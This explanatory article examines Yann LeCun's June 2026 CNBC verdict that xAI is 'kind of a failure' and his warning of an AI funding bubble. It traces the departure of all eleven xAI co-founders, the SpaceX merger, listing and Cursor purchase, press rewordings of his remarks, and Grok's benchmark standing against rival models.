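# Yann LeCun's June 2026 verdict on xAI and his warning of an AI bubble

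## What LeCun said, and who the parties are

On 18 June 2026 the American business broadcaster CNBC published an interview with Yann LeCun, one of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI. LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In the interview he wrote off xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, and then gave his view of the whole industry's finances. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX had listed its shares on the stock market on 12 June, so its new shareholders also owned part of xAI.

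LeCun said that xAI has failed and cannot compete with the strongest AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that investors are paying for most people's use of AI, and that this cannot last. He also said that nobody will have AI systems that reliably carry out all sorts of tasks by themselves until developers build them on "world models", which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

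eWeek's *Godfather of AI Says Musk's xAI Is a 'Failure'* (2026) has some of the fullest English quotations. "xAI is kind of a failure, frankly," LeCun told CNBC, citing the loss of its founding team. He thought Musk's treatment of that team had since made it very hard to hire top people. When the interviewer asked whether he thought xAI could compete at the frontier, he answered, "No, I don't." He also brought up xAI's huge data centres, where the company rents capacity to firms including Google and Anthropic. In his view, Musk rents them out because he has no other way to get his money back.

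LeCun said of the industry that prices are going up and running costs are coming down, "but not nearly fast enough", so all the companies lose money and "the use for most people is funded by the investors." He said they will have to raise prices or cut costs, or there will be "a big bubble explosion". A bubble is a rise in prices or investment that later earnings cannot justify and that ends in a sharp fall. LeCun presented a collapse as what happens if the companies neither raise prices nor cut costs. He gave no timing in the quoted remarks except that the present situation can't go on for very long.

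LeCun also praised Musk's other companies, which most headlines left out. The Chinese finance portal 金融界 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆锐评马斯克* (2026) that he said SpaceX does outstanding work. He also said that he owns a Tesla and that its driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, is not really full self-driving but is useful. These remarks are weak evidence against the theory that LeCun simply dislikes everything Musk is involved in. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February, so his praise is consistent with his verdict on xAI only if by "SpaceX" he meant the rockets and satellites.

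The location of the CNBC interview is less certain than its date, since neither eWeek nor 金融界 says where it took place. Paris is likely, because LeCun appeared there that June at VivaTech, an annual technology conference. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes his fireside chat at VivaTech with the journalist Steven Levy, but that was a separate event with different remarks. His complaint about money would have been well received at the conference. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI wake-up call*, listed a growing demand for return on investment among its dominant themes.

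### LeCun's career

Newspapers often call LeCun a "godfather of AI". Techzine observed that headline writers use the title loosely, but it usually goes to LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. LeCun earned his share mostly for his work on convolutional neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. A convolutional network looks for small patterns, such as edges or curves, everywhere in an image, then combines them into larger ones until it can tell one object from another. LeCun's network LeNet, from the 1990s, was an early success of the method.

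That record is a good reason to listen when LeCun talks about what a kind of AI model can and can't learn. It is much less relevant to what OpenAI spends to answer a question, or to whether Musk can recruit. Two of the three claims in the interview are about business, and he has no more inside information about that than other well-connected people in the field.

He left Meta late in 2025. By the account he gave Levy, as French Tech Journal reports it, researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, had been working on world models under the internal name AMI, with the backing of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Then in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new unit, TBD Lab, to connect FAIR with the group that built Llama, Meta's family of language models. The new unit's short-term goals drew FAIR in, there was talk of restricting what its scientists could publish, and LeCun had had enough.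 He insists he is not bitter. He kept the name AMI for his new company, AMI Labs, and investors quickly took an interest. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) appeared on 19 December, before the company had launched. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, on the premise that the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are a technical dead end.

### Language models, tokens and agents

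OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell similar AI products. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes Claude and has done particularly well with corporate customers. xAI makes Grok, which few large companies had adopted by June, according to Techzine.

Each of these products runs on a large language model, or LLM, an AI model that developers train to predict the next piece of text. A model has to learn a good deal about programming to predict the next line of a computer program well, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. At VivaTech, LeCun called LLMs superhuman at translation and at some coding, but he rejects the belief that bigger LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence. He calls people who hold that belief "LLM pilled".

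The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so a 600-word letter is roughly 800 tokens. AI companies measure use in tokens and usually charge businesses and programmers by the token. Producing tokens takes compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. xAI has a great deal of it in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

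An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. A chatbot asked why a program crashes writes one answer. An agent given the same job opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and every round uses more tokens that somebody has to pay for. This connects LeCun's second and third claims. OpenAI and Anthropic are betting heavily on agents. If he is right, LLMs will never make agents reliable, and agents use a lot of what the two companies already sell at a loss. LeCun made the connection himself. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* reports that he thinks running systems at this level of performance costs far more than users are generally willing to pay.

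LeCun says xAI cannot compete at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because that level keeps rising, a company can improve its models every month and still fall behind. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on 1 June, uses the word more loosely. Its glossary defines a frontier model as a leading-edge, sophisticated LLM "such as Grok". By that definition, Grok is at the frontier however it compares with its rivals, and LeCun's claim is false. The claim is only worth arguing about in the relative sense, with Grok measured against the best models from other companies.

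### How SpaceX came to own xAI

xAI had already grown into more than an AI lab before SpaceX bought it. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network that used to be Twitter. SpaceX and xAI then signed a merger agreement dated 31 January 2026, and Musk announced the purchase on 2 February, the day it took effect. SpaceX now reports its results in segments, and the AI segment covers Grok, the data centres and X together. Several reports of the LeCun interview mention that this segment made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that its running expenses, research and training included, exceeded its revenue by that much. The figure is accurate, but it covers a social network as well as an AI developer.

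SpaceX's merger with xAI valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, with SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) and Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Two reports misapply the total. In the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *“AI教父”最新警告*, wrote that the merger valued xAI alone at $1.25 trillion, and Paul (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Elon Musk’s xAI ‘Kind Of A Failure’*, attached the sum to a combined AI business. The mistake makes xAI look five times as valuable as it was. It is easy to make from a headline such as Fortune's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026), where the sum reads like a purchase price.

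The $250 billion price for xAI is weak evidence against LeCun's view that the business has failed, because two of Musk's companies settled it between themselves. SpaceX's filing describes the merger as one between companies under common control. SpaceX paid in its own shares rather than cash, giving 0.1433 of a share for each xAI share.

The stock-market listing let the public buy shares in the combined company, which were to trade on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol SPCX. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), dated 5 June, gives an expected price of $135 a share and a base offer of 555,555,555 new shares, for a total of $75 billion. Buyers got a share of the profits but very little say in how the company is run. SpaceX has a second class of stock with ten votes a share, and it told investors in the 1 June filing that Musk would be able to control the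 outcome of shareholder votes. LeCun's main complaint about xAI is how Musk treats people, and the new shareholders couldn't replace Musk if they came to agree with it.

SpaceX also renamed the AI business SpaceXAI. The change seems to have been recent, or still under way, when LeCun spoke. The glossary of 1 June uses "xAI", while the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) tagged its story about the interview, *“AI教父”断言xAI失败，警告行业泡沫风险，质疑头部公司估值* (2026), "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". LeCun and nearly everyone who quoted him said "xAI".

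### What the press made of it

The story spread around the world within a day or so, and some reports dropped the hedge from LeCun's spoken phrase "kind of a failure". In Brazil, Anhesini (2026), in *"Padrinho da IA" diz que empresa de Musk é um fracasso*, left it out of the headline and wrote in the summary that LeCun had classed xAI as a commercial and technical failure, which is more clear-cut than anything in the English quotations. The Polish site Spider's Web also wrote "it's a failure" in the headline of *Elon Musk miał zdominować AI. Pionier branży* (2026). The Swedish report was more careful. Colliander (2026), in *"AI-gudfader" sågar Musks AI*, kept the equivalent of "a kind of failure" in the text.

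American and European technology sites mostly treated the interview as part of a long-running quarrel between the two men. Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’* put the feud in its headline and described LeCun as enjoying his freedom from the big AI companies. The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* took nearly the opposite view, calling him "the least disinterested person to say it", given what AMI Labs sells. Both descriptions are fair, because LeCun no longer has an employer to protect but has a company that stands to gain if investors lose faith in LLMs. Gizmodo was also one of the few outlets to question the bubble warning on its merits. Its writer pointed out that start-ups such as Uber spent investors' cash for years to push out competitors and then raised their prices. xAI and SpaceX did not comment, according to The Next Web.

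Some of the rewording affects the meaning. The Next Web summarized his argument about money as AI services "getting more expensive to run than the labs can charge for", which suggests rising costs. In the quotation that follows, LeCun says that running costs are falling, but not fast enough. TechSpot has him saying that "labs like OpenAI and Anthropic" must raise prices or cut costs. The Next Web starts its quotation after the subject of that sentence, and eWeek has "they're" instead. It is therefore unclear whether he named the two companies there or was still talking about "all of those companies", including xAI.

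The reports differ most on LeCun's remark about xAI's founders. Paul quotes him as saying that the founding team has "departed". TechSpot prints the same sentence but closes the quotation marks after "has", which makes "departed" the reporter's word. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the team "has left, or was fired", and notes that he conceded some uncertainty. This last version is probably closest to what he said, because it follows naturally from the "has" where TechSpot's quotation ends, and an editor who wanted a clean sentence would have had a reason to cut the hesitation and use a neutral verb. It is also a different allegation, because it raises the possibility that xAI's founder chose to dismiss the people he started with, rather than losing them, perhaps to better offers. LeCun evidently wasn't sure which had happened.

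## The departure of xAI's founding team

LeCun's case against xAI begins with its founding team, the 11 people who started the company with Musk in 2023. The last of them left on 27 March 2026, almost three months before the interview, so LeCun was right that the team had gone. He was also right to hesitate between "has left" and "was fired". Five of the founders seem to have resigned voluntarily, and Musk appears to have pushed out two. The evidence doesn't establish whether the other four chose to leave.

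Counts of xAI's founders differ because some include Musk. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch that the company's website listed 12 men, including Musk. Headlines in February 2026 reported that half the founding team had left, which meant six of the 12, with five of Musk's 11 recruits still at the company. A month later, The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026) mistakenly referred to 12 co-founders who had helped Musk set up the company.

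Any rival would have been glad to hire most of these people. Most had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its London AI lab. Jimmy Ba, an assistant professor in Toronto, had studied under Hinton and co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers during training. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the paper has more than 95,000 citations. Not all 11 were star researchers. Ross Nordeen had been a technical program manager for Tesla's Autopilot software, and Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* describes him as one of Musk's closest deputies.

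### Eleven exits in two years

Kyle Kosic, who ran xAI's infrastructure, was the first co-founder to leave. Fortune (2024) dated his move to OpenAI to April 2024, when Musk was suing the company. Later reports say mid-2024, probably because the news only came out at the end of June. Kosic has since left OpenAI for a start-up led by Jeff Bezos that is building AI to understand the physical world, according to The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI*.

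Christian Szegedy, a former Google researcher, left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, followed in August to launch a venture capital firm (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Three departures in almost two and a half years aren't many for an AI company, because researchers in the field often switch labs or start something of their own.

The other eight left within ten weeks. Greg Yang stepped down on 20 January 2026, after a diagnosis of Lyme disease. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February. A week later Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure, and Ba did the same within a day. Reports date Wu's announcement to either 9 or 10 February, probably because it came late in the evening in California. Toby Pohlen posted his farewell late on 26 February, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (Sen, 2026). Zihang Dai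 left in the second week of March. Guodong Zhang announced his exit on 12 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the next day.

That left Manuel Kroiss and Nordeen. According to *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), published on 28 March, Business Insider reported on Wednesday, 25 March, that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, and then that Nordeen had left on Friday, 27 March. Some later accounts say only that Musk's co-founders had all gone by May 2026, which is true but imprecise, because Musk was the only founder left by the end of March.

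Seven of those eight exits came after the merger, which could have contributed to them. Musk was preparing to list SpaceX on the stock market and overhauled xAI's management in February. The founders presumably held shares that the merger had turned into shares of a company about to go public, so they could afford to leave. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Business Insider that people who leave at such a moment are either cashing out or have lost faith in the management. That leaves out Yang's illness and anyone Musk got rid of. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, said companies usually take steps to keep their top people before a listing, so Musk either failed to keep these founders or made the unusual choice not to try.

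The table lists the founders in the order they left. A dash means the reason or job is unconfirmed.

| Co-founder | Role at xAI | Left | Reason he gave | Next employer or venture | Kind of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Head of infrastructure | April 2024 | — | OpenAI, later Project Prometheus | Resigned |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher, formerly at Google | February 2025 | — | — | Probably resigned |
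| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | To start an investment firm | His own venture capital firm | Resigned |
| Greg Yang | Researcher, formerly at Microsoft | 20 January 2026 | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI while he recovers | Resigned |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 or 10 February 2026 | Time for his "next chapter" | — | Unknown |
| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To rethink "the big picture" | — | Unknown |
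| Toby Pohlen | Head of computer use, then of Macrohard | 26 February 2026 | Sleep, and time to think | None announced when he left | Probably resigned |
| Zihang Dai | Worked on Grok Code | Second week of March 2026 | — | Epochal | Unknown |
| Guodong Zhang | Led Grok Code and Grok Imagine | 12 March 2026 | — | Epochal | Pushed out |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining, then coding models | Late March 2026 | — | Epochal | Unknown |
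| Ross Nordeen | Musk's operational deputy | 27 March 2026 | — | — | Probably pushed out |

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched a start-up called Epochal in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, describes its first tool, Time Portal, which lets AI agents browse the web as it was at some point in the past. Three of the last four founders to leave xAI are therefore building AI together again, without Musk. Of the five founders in the table with a new employer or company, only Kosic went straight to a direct competitor, so there is little evidence here that rivals simply hired the team away.

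### Who resigned and whom Musk pushed out

The evidence that founders resigned is strongest for those who had a clear reason to leave. Kosic took a job at a competitor, and Babuschkin started a firm. Yang was ill, and Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reports that he would stay on as an informal adviser, which would be unusual after a dismissal.

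Pohlen probably belongs with them. Musk had put him in charge of one of xAI's four new divisions only 15 days before he quit, and there is no report that Musk changed his mind about him. Pohlen wrote that his first priority was to sleep for more than eight hours, according to Business Today (2026). There is less evidence about Szegedy. TechCrunch's *Nearly half of xAI's founding team has now left the company* said in February that five departures, including Szegedy's, had by all accounts "all been amicable". That was before the March reports, which were much less friendly.

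Zhang resigned, but he is the clearest case of a founder whom Musk pushed out. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times, whose report The Sun Daily carried, that Musk blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties. Zhang then told colleagues he was leaving.

It is a little strange that Zhang took the blame for coding, because in the structure Musk had announced a month earlier, Kroiss ran coding and Zhang ran Imagine, which makes images and video. Business Insider reports that Zhang led both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, so Musk may have held him responsible for work from before the reorganisation. Reports also differ on his role. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* calls him head of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, but The Next Web says Kroiss held that job.

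Nordeen's exit looks like a dismissal, though nobody has established that it was. He abruptly lost access to the company's systems and vanished from a group chat that included Musk and hundreds of engineers, according to Business Insider. He made no announcement but later posted a hiking picture captioned "Touching some grass." When Gizmodo covered LeCun's interview in June, it reported that Musk had forced Nordeen out. Business Insider had not quite said that, and companies often cut off employees' access the day they resign, especially where trade secrets are involved. But the surprise of people who knew him makes dismissal more likely. "I thought he'd go down with the ship," a former colleague said. Nordeen was a friend of Musk's cousin and had helped with the takeover of Twitter in 2022.

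Wu and Ba both announced their departures as their own decisions, but there are signs of pressure. Business Insider says their roles had narrowed before they left. Reuters' *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models. They may have quit in protest at their reduced roles, or because they took the change as a sign that they should leave. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wu and Ba haven't said.

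There is even less information about Dai and Kroiss. The Sun Daily's headline has Musk "ousting" more than one founder, but the article says only that Dai reportedly left that week. Kroiss told people he was going, which suggests a resignation. But he ran coding, the part of the business Musk was unhappiest with, and his job would not have looked safe three weeks earlier. The Next Web concluded from the 11 exits that every founder had "chosen to leave", which is too strong, at least for Zhang.

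### Musk's two explanations

Musk first explained the exits on 11 February, the day after Ba left. He wrote on X that he had reorganised xAI so that it could move faster, and that this had meant "parting ways with some people", according to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026). The wording implies that at least some of the departures were the company's decision. Business Insider mentions a post in which Musk "appeared to suggest" that he had fired co-founders, but doesn't quote it.

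Musk went further at a staff meeting the same day, a video of which xAI posted publicly on X. He said the company had "reached a certain scale" and that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* quotes him at length and lists the new structure. Aman Madaan would run the Grok chatbot and voice products, Kroiss the coding models and machine learning infrastructure, Zhang the Imagine team, and Pohlen Macrohard, a project to automate the work of whole companies with AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told the staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

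On its own, Musk's explanation that some people are suited only to a company's early stages is reasonable for Wu and Ba. Many good researchers dislike running a large organisation, and founders often leave when their company stops being a start-up. But Musk had just put three founders in charge of three of the four divisions, which he presumably wouldn't have done if he thought they were suited only to the early stages. All three were gone by the end of March. Either he misjudged them badly in February or something else drove them away, and his explanation doesn't account for their departures in either case.

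The second account came on 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. He added that Tesla had once gone through something similar. The Next Web dates the admission to 13 March and reports that Musk also acknowledged that xAI's coding tools couldn't compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On Friday 13 March, he also apologised to the talented people whom xAI had turned down over the years, often without an interview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that he and a colleague were going through the old applications to find them.

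Musk's admission that xAI needed rebuilding is the best single piece of evidence for LeCun's view of the company, because Musk had the most to lose by making it. He was three months away from selling shares in xAI. Tesla had invested $2 billion in the company in January, at a valuation of about $230 billion, and Tesla's shareholders were suing Musk over the investment, so the admission can't have helped his defence.

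The admission is also convenient for Musk because it puts the fault on the people who had just left. He had run xAI from the day it started, so if it was built wrong, he was in charge at the time. His claim that the company was built wrong from the start is also hard to reconcile with his description of the departing founders, a month earlier in February, as people suited to the early stages of a company.

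Tesla's history suggests that a company can lose its founders to a quarrel with Musk and still do extremely well. By Business Insider's account, Musk ousted Tesla's co-founder and chief executive, Martin Eberhard, in 2008, and the other co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, followed him out. Tesla went through two more chief executives before Musk took the job himself and built the company into the most valuable carmaker in the world. Business Insider objects to the comparison because Tesla had hardly any competitors in electric cars in 2008, whereas xAI has to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic while it rebuilds. The objection seems right, since xAI probably can't lose a few years and still succeed, as Tesla could.

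### Senior engineers and Macrohard

Other employees left xAI too. Nolan counted at least six other researchers who left within a few weeks of Wu and Ba, along with a general counsel, a chief financial officer and a head of product engineering over the previous year. By mid-March, about a dozen senior engineers had left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though that count probably overlaps with Nolan's. Business Insider reports that xAI cut dozens more jobs in the Imagine and Macrohard teams from February on.

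Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, was xAI's most ambitious project. Musk wanted it to be a software company staffed by AI agents that could do whatever an office worker does at a computer. Pohlen, who had led xAI's work on computer use, took charge of it in the February reorganisation. He held the job for 16 days, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. By mid-March, xAI had reportedly put the project on "pause".

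Quiroz-Gutierrez blames the pause on the loss of talent, and the order of events fits. But Musk had been complaining privately about Macrohard's progress, according to insiders who spoke to Business Insider, and several of its leads left. Pohlen may have left because the project was already in trouble. Both explanations are probably partly true. Pohlen can't have achieved much in two weeks as leader, but his departure meant the team had to start again under someone else.

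After the pause, Musk brought in Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to restart Macrohard, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*. Business Insider reports that it became a joint project of xAI and Tesla. Most companies that lose a whole layer of leaders have to hire replacements on the open market, but Musk could borrow some from his other companies, an advantage that LeCun's argument leaves out. It is less certain whether people who built driving software can replace people who built language models.

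### How Musk treated the team

Gizmodo quotes LeCun as saying that Musk has "not behaved in sort of very good ways" toward the previous team. LeCun gave no example in that remark and never worked at xAI, so readers have to judge the accusation by what other people have reported.

The Financial Times reported in March that Musk had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI's work, and that they dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate. They closely examined the quality of xAI's training data, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Staff complained that the upheaval was hurting morale. Researchers kept leaving, some because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burnt them out and others because rivals offered them more. eWeek lists very heavy workloads, compulsory office attendance and lucrative offers from competitors among the causes, and mentions an accusation that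 Musk asked engineers to skew results toward his own politics. Theo Wayt of The Information wrote in February that when Musk is focused on a problem, he either fires people or makes their lives so miserable that they quit.

Some of this is ordinary. An owner who thinks a product is bad may send in auditors, and long hours are common at AI companies. People who joined a Musk company in 2023 also had fair warning, because he had taken over Twitter a few months earlier and got rid of most of its staff. The reported treatment of Zhang and Nordeen is harder to excuse. Musk blamed Zhang for a failing product and took away most of his job, and Nordeen, who had been among Musk's closest deputies, abruptly lost access to the company's systems.

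A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank has sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal reported the lawsuit in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) on 11 June, a week before LeCun's interview. The lawsuit gives only the engineer's side. He wasn't a founder, and his complaint is separate from the founders' departures.

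The founders have said almost nothing against Musk in public. Ba offered him "enormous thanks", according to Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026), and said he would stay close as a friend of the team. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reports that he also wrote that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably arrive within a year. That makes the timing of his departure puzzling. Wu wrote in a post, quoted in PCMag's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders*, that a small team "armed with AIs can move mountains", which sounds as if he wants to start a company. In a farewell excerpted in FeedBagel's *Co-founder Igor Babuschkin Departs Elon Musk’s xAI Startup*, Babuschkin recalled talking with Musk for hours about AI on the day they met. Pohlen thanked Musk for teaching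 him about speed and "product perfectionism", and Musk thanked him in return.

Yang came closest to a complaint. He thought he had caught Lyme disease long before, but noticed no symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system". He blamed his own effort and didn't mention Musk.

The farewell posts are poor evidence of how the founders felt. The founders presumably owned shares whose value depended on SpaceX's listing, they were writing on a social network that Musk controls, and nobody in a small industry gains by insulting a former boss. But the posts do count against the strongest reading of LeCun's remark, that Musk mistreated the whole team, because several founders wrote more warmly than politeness required. On the evidence, Musk drove nearly everyone very hard and treated a few of them badly at the end.

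The turmoil continued after LeCun spoke. In July, *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report of an identity crisis at the company. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* later reported the dismissal of around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team Zhang had once led.

### Founder turnover at OpenAI and Anthropic

When xAI had lost only six founders, Nolan already thought the scale of the exits unusual even for AI. The two companies LeCun compares it with support that view, though they differ greatly from each other. OpenAI started in December 2015 with 11 founders, including Altman and Musk. By August 2024 eight had left, leaving only Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Anthropic's seven founders were all still there four years after they started it in 2021.

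| Company | Founders, including the chief executive | Left | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 12 | 11 | Three years |
| OpenAI | 11 | 8 | Almost nine years |
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 | Four years |

"Founder" means something slightly different in each row. xAI gave the title to everyone on its first staff list, so some of its founders were closer to early employees, who leave more readily. That might explain a gap between xAI and Anthropic, but hardly one of 11 departures to none. xAI's founders also left unusually quickly. Eight left between 20 January and 27 March, a number OpenAI took most of a decade to reach.

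OpenAI's history still complicates LeCun's argument. It lost eight of its 11 founders, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but stayed at the frontier and is one of the two companies he says xAI can't match. OpenAI had years to train their successors, which Musk did not. Even so, its example suggests that the loss of xAI's entire founding team doesn't by itself show that the company has failed.

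## Whether xAI can compete at the frontier

LeCun told CNBC in June that xAI could not compete at the frontier. He was right about where xAI stood at the time, but too confident that it couldn't catch up. Grok was then well behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and behind several Chinese models that anyone can download. Eight weeks later, a new version of Grok scored about as well as OpenAI's best public model. xAI seems to have slipped since then, and in November Musk said the version he was testing was worse than one of Anthropic's models.

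### What the argument needs

LeCun's quoted remarks are brief, but he seems to reason that xAI has lost its founding team and that Musk's bad treatment of that team puts off other top researchers. On this view, a lab that can't hire top researchers can't build the best models, so xAI can't compete and has failed as an AI lab.

The team has gone. LeCun has worked with AI researchers for years, so he is better placed than most people to judge whether Musk's conduct puts them off. But his company, AMI Labs, was competing with xAI for some of the same people, which gave him a reason to make xAI sound unattractive. His argument that trouble hiring will lead to worse models is weaker, because it assumes that a lab has to persuade good researchers to join one at a time, when Musk could also buy a company that already employed them.

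"Failure" is ambiguous too. It could mean that Grok is worse than the best models, that too few people pay for it, or that xAI can't recover. Model quality doesn't determine how many customers a lab has. LeCun's "kind of a failure" most naturally describes xAI's record up to June, in both models and business. His answer that xAI couldn't compete sounds more like a prediction, which later events could prove wrong.

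### The recruits from Cursor and the purchase of the company

Musk was already recruiting while the last founders were leaving. In March, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, he hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere. xAI badly needed their expertise. Futurism's *Starting Over* put Grok a distant third in AI coding and reported that users found Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model xAI released in August 2025, sacrificed reasoning for speed.

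Musk's apology that month to the people xAI had rejected complicates LeCun's premise. Those applicants had wanted to work for Musk and xAI turned them down, so part of its problem was bad selection. But they had applied before most of the founders left, and some may have changed their minds since. The apology doesn't show how many came back.

A much bigger step followed on 21 April, when Musk's company and Cursor announced that they would train models together, under a deal that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor. FX Leaders' *Elon Musk Places $60 Billion Bet on AI Coding Startup Cursor* describes the alternatives as a $10 billion collaboration or a $60 billion acquisition. The newsletter mtslive, in *8/14*, explains the deal much as a critic of xAI might, saying that Musk needed a team that had already proved it could build great models.

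SpaceX exercised the option shortly after its stock-market listing in June, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). It paid in shares, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026), and completed the purchase around 15 August. The price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November, and almost a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for xAI in February.

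The purchase was expensive, but SpaceX could afford it. The stock market valued the company at more than $2 trillion after the listing, so issuing $60 billion in new shares diluted existing shareholders by roughly 3%. Few AI labs could make a purchase of that size without giving up a much larger stake.

The purchase is ambiguous evidence about hiring. LeCun could fairly say that a company that recruits easily does not need to spend $60 billion on another company's staff. But SpaceX also got a popular product, its customers and its data on how programmers work, any of which could have justified much of the price. The purchase does show that Musk could acquire an experienced AI team after the founders had left, whatever researchers thought of him.

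Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* cites a report in The Information that 45 of Cursor's staff had left since April. Cursor was also hiring quickly, and its headcount grew. Nobody has reported why the 45 left, and some people leave after any takeover, so the departures are weak evidence for LeCun's verdict.

Musk also used some of his existing engineers to help rewrite the programs that xAI uses to train and run its models. They had worked on software for SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service and Starship rocket. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in December that the job took about six to eight months. LeCun's argument is about star researchers, but much of the work at an AI lab is this kind of engineering, and SpaceX has many people who can do it.

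### Grok's releases, from first place to catching up

xAI had been at the frontier before. It built Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024 and used it to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in *xAI*, his archive of notes on the company, judged at the time that Grok 3 appeared to be state of the art.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025 and did better still. Scientific American reported that it ranked first on the Intelligence Index, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, produces the index by running the same tests on each model and combining the results into one score. The tests cover agentic tasks, programming, general knowledge and science. Some use questions that the company keeps private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

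By June 2026, xAI had lost its lead. Two days before LeCun's interview, Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable to the public at the time, 56 for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. xAI's latest model, Grok 4.3, scored 38, a figure worked out from later results. Three Chinese models that anyone can download for free, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6, scored 43 or 44, even though xAI had some of the largest data centres in the world.

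SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, less than three weeks after the interview was published. The model had 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), three times as many as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked it just behind Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ahead of all Google's models. Its score was 16 points higher than Grok 4.3's.

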